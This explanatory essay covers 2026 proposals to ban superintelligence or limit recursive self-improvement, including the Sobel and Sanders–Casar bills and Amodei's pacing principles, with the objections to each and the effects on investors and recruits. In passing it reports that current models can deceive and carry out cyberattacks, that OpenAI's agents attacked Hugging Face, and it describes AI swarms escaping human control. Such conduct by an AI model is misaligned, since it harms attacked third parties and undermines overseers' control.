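Legislators who doubt an AI company's promises can go further than requiring inspections and try to stop the company from building its most dangerous product. In September 2026, politicians in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Neither had become law by early December, but AI companies plan years ahead, so a law that might pass can affect what they do now.

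### Three kinds of limit

Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence. Others want to ban or limit recursive self-improvement, which could produce superintelligence before anyone has time to check it. The heads of several AI companies want only a slower pace of development.

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to AI Safety Newsletter. They came from both sides of American politics and included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, as Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

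The signatories want the ban to last until there is scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe, and strong public buy-in. The second condition would come close to making a social licence a legal requirement. A mine's neighbours often have to fight a project that already has permits, but under the Statement a developer could not start until the public had agreed. People could refuse even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, for example because they did not want one company to have so much power.

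The two conditions resemble the test of rightful permission, which requires both consent and proper care. But it is unclear what would count as strong buy-in, or whose buy-in would be needed. A referendum in the United States would leave out a farmer in Chad. An assembly like the one Landemore proposes would include such people, but somebody would still have to decide how large a majority was enough.

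A limit on self-improvement would take effect before AI reached superintelligence. Amodei proposed one on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A developer whose new model was much more capable than the last would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Researchers would use the time to study the new model.

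Suppose that AI eventually lets a company produce a new generation of models every 30 days, or about 12 a year. A mandatory 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 90 days and allow about four generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow three. The rule would matter much less if each generation took a year anyway, so it would mainly slow rapid self-improvement. It also leaves a gap, because the company might keep using its previous model to build the next one during the wait.

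The mildest proposal came from the companies' own staff. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that they were asking for preparations, not for anyone to slow down yet.

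| Proposal | Kind of limit | What companies could not do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Ban, with conditions for lifting it | Build superintelligence before scientists and the public agree | Open letter |
| Alex Sobel's bill (UK) | Ban | Develop, deploy or operate superintelligence | Government opposed |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill (US) | Permanent ban and temporary pause | Build superintelligence, or train other advanced models until a new regulator has made rules | In committee |
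| Casar's "skinny bill" (US) | Limit on self-improvement | Let self-improvement continue unchecked | An idea he described in November |
| Amodei's principles | Limit on self-improvement, and safety standards | Use a much stronger model to improve its successor for 60 to 90 days | Outline for a law |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Slower pace, if needed | Nothing yet | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |

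### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

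The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but backbench bills rarely become law when the government opposes them.

Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI published the letter, presents it as a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The resignation may have persuaded some people to sign. But according to Miotti's dates, Coxon gave his warning on the day Sobel introduced his bill, so the campaign must already have begun.

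On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" because it might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: humans must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must benefit the public. These guardrails set conditions for building advanced AI but do not include a ban on superintelligence.

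### The American bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill would ban superintelligence and pause work on any AI system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. People who recklessly broke some parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

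Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that, after the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and could lose it. American developers would then need a legal licence, like the one Cruise needed in California, that an official could suspend after an accident. Amodei's principles would also let an authority halt the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, so the company and the senator partly agree on this point.

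The White House opposes a ban on superintelligence or anything like it. An executive order rules out mandatory licences for new models, and Trump wrote in a September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

### What the elections and polls showed

When Sanders introduced the bill, he said "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Six weeks later, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers, then demanded that her party put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day.

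The clearest votes on AI in the election were the local ones on data centres, and Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, also attributes those mainly to local costs and nuisances. He counts about 33 successful restrictions out of roughly 45 measures, fewer than The National Law Review did. On either count, the results don't show that voters support a ban on superintelligence, because a voter can reject a local data centre without objecting to superintelligence being built elsewhere.

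Polls on the pace of AI don't measure support for a ban either, because many of the Americans who think AI is developing too fast may want tests and inspections rather than a ban. Support probably also depends heavily on how a pollster describes the ban. People may be more willing to prohibit "AI that could escape human control" than "AI that could cure cancer", although both phrases could describe the same system. They may also answer differently about a ban that ends when scientists agree and one that never ends. Wording already seems to matter in polls on whether AI does more harm than good, and a ban is less familiar and has more details to get wrong.

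The new majority does not make the Sanders and Casar bill likely to pass. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill will also lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends, though Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Casar seems to have adjusted to these odds. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) recounts an interview released on 11 November in which he said a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone might attract some Republicans. There are a few signs that he could be right. For example, Miotti quotes Vice President JD Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

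### The case for a ban

Miotti argues that slowing AI development would not reduce the greatest danger, superintelligence, which he defines as swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. If companies reached superintelligence in 2032 instead of 2028, everyone would face the same danger four years later. A swarm built in any country, he argues, could overpower any government. He therefore wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere and leave other AI alone.

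Amodei thinks a delay can make superintelligence safer. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

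The disagreement is mostly about whether people can learn to control superintelligence by studying weaker systems. If they can, Miotti is wrong to say that extra time achieves nothing. If a model becomes uncontrollable only once it is far more capable than anything researchers have studied, the extra time may make them overconfident. Nobody knows which is true, which is an argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the Statement does.

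Amodei's fifth principle, which would let authorities block a model whose safety did not match its capabilities, could have a similar effect. Under that rule, regulators might refuse permission for superintelligence for decades or grant it after a week of tests, depending on how strict they were. Campaigners who do not trust regulators therefore have good reason to want the prohibition in the law itself.

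### Objections to a ban

A law against superintelligence must define it. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than requiring AI to greatly exceed the best humans at nearly everything. Miotti's definition creates a different problem, because a developer can always claim that humans can control its system.

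Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed to a more immediate problem with the bill, which would also forbid any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell.

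Better drafting could solve part of this, but a narrow bill on self-improvement would need careful definitions too. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, so AI already helps to build AI. If the law banned only self-improvement with no human involved, a company could avoid the ban by employing one person to give routine approval each day.

Inspectors would also have to check whether companies were obeying. They can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can judge a model's intelligence, which is why the bill uses a computing threshold and Miotti wants to use Western control over advanced chips. But a threshold measures the computing used in training, and better methods could produce the same abilities with less. The American body that studies advanced AI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.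 A department that started from that base might take years to become fully staffed, and the pause would last until then.

American officials who object to a ban most often point to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Miotti replies that superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it. He proposes that a coalition of countries ban it at home, make agreements with others and deter anyone who refuses. His argument would persuade only governments that believe the danger is real. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence would see the coalition's ban as a chance to get ahead.

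The last main objection is that a ban would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Miotti's ban would still allow medical AI, but the American bill's pause would stop work on many advanced models that are far from superintelligent. If those models would have sped up the search for a cancer drug, some patients would die waiting for it. The number would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether existing models could do the same work.

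Some critics of AI companies think both sides are worrying about the wrong thing. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, believes that superintelligence is not coming and that the danger is the people who control the technology. If she is right, a ban would prohibit nothing and distract from surveillance and automated warfare, which already exist.

### Investors and buyers

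A bill that never passes can still lower a company's value if investors think it might pass. TechRadar notes that AI companies' valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out the largest one. So far, there is little sign that investors have taken the possibility of a ban seriously.

Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical personal newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that the shares rose about 7% on the November morning when Amodei's second essay publicised the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the essay, but it does suggest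 that the six-week delay did not frighten them.

The essay, which was about slowing AI down, did hurt other companies. In it, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which it could now write faster with Claude. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell because investors worried that AI was moving quickly.

Investors may also make a ban less likely. About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so a ban might shrink voters' pensions, and they might blame the politicians who voted for it.

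The American bill would affect business customers, because nobody could fine-tune a covered model (train it further for a particular task) during the pause. A hospital planning to adapt a model to its own records over three years might ask for a clause letting it leave the contract, or choose a smaller model below the threshold. There is no public record of a buyer doing either because of the bills.

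The government has already interrupted buyers' supply of AI models in other ways. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay part of a release (Fortune, 2026). A sensible customer would plan for another interruption whether or not superintelligence is banned.

### Recruits and lobbyists

AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so what those researchers think about safety can affect what companies do. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

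He has an interest in believing this, and he does not name a practice that spread in this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about a practice. Other companies would then copy it because of a false impression of how much candidates care, though the result might still be good.

Staff have made their views public. By thezvi's account, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed "Pacing the Frontier", though the staff totals are LinkedIn estimates. Some employees went further and endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.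 These employees kept working for companies whose products the bill might outlaw. Recruits who dislike a company's position on a ban could work elsewhere, but nobody has counted how many do.

The effect on lobbying is better documented, at least in that companies have lobbied for limits. Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier" and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The company's role in the wording makes the letter weaker evidence of independent pressure from its staff.

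A company that helps write a demand can also keep it mild. The letter describes possible future tools and does not commit any company to use them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI, accused its writers of playing down the danger. He said officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. In thezvi's view, the careful wording allowed so many senior people to sign.

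Amodei's November proposals are harder to dismiss as an attempt to avoid stricter rules, because he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed every AI regulation.

### Moderate rules beside a ban

A 90-day waiting period looks modest next to a law that could send executives to prison. Social movement researchers call this a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group makes a moderate one seem more reasonable. This effect could help Amodei, whose proposals would have seemed drastic without calls for a ban.

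Amodei said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Sanders did not announce his bill until September, so it cannot explain Amodei's position. Earlier calls for a ban, such as the Statement on Superintelligence, could still have influenced him.

Burnham's change of tone fits the theory better. His government refused a ban in September and proposed international guardrails in November. But he gave other reasons, including a briefing from the government's AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies, so he might have said the same things without Sobel's bill.

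AI executives can also strengthen calls for a ban. Miotti cites chief executives' warnings of extinction to support one, and Sanders likewise cites the warnings of leading scientists. When executives say their product might kill everyone, they make the radical position sound reasonable, whatever they intended.

A radical group can also harm moderate ones by association. According to thezvi, some opponents of "Pacing the Frontier" treated its signatories as allies of the campaign against data centres. A radical group's effect on moderate ones probably also depends on whether people find it radical because of its tactics or its demands. The campaigners for a ban have mostly used ordinary tactics, such as bills, letters and a march in London. People who would be alarmed by sabotage may barely notice these campaigners, in which case the campaigners do not make other groups look moderate.

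### Slowing down together

Public pressure usually limits what a company can do. With AI, it might also let companies slow down, which several of them say they want to do but cannot do alone. The signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself.

In the example of Alder and Birch, each company had a reason to skip its safety tests, but both ended up worse off than if both had tested. A law requiring the tests would leave both companies richer. If public alarm persuaded legislators to pass it, the alarm would give both companies more freedom to act, because Alder could run its tests without losing customers to Birch.

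Amodei's September essay follows this reasoning. He wants each company to let outside evaluators work inside it first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and after that governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He says that pacing does not mean stopping. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he argued that every developer should act as though its own agents had done it. OpenAI's failure may therefore have made a competitor more careful.

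Companies cannot simply make the agreement themselves. Competitors who agree to delay their products look much like a cartel, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Voters who want AI to slow down give politicians a reason to provide that support.

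By early December there was no joint slowdown, and companies had taken the documented steps alone. Anthropic was delaying its next model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It was also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic had acted in advance. He did not attribute the delay to the ban bills either, so it is only a possibility that they influenced the decision.

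These steps show that a company can slow down a little without waiting for its competitors. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how much it slowed. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, while its next model was on hold.

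A law would set the same dates for every company and have someone check compliance. Until there is one, executives can say they would slow down much further if their competitors did, and nobody can find out whether they mean it.
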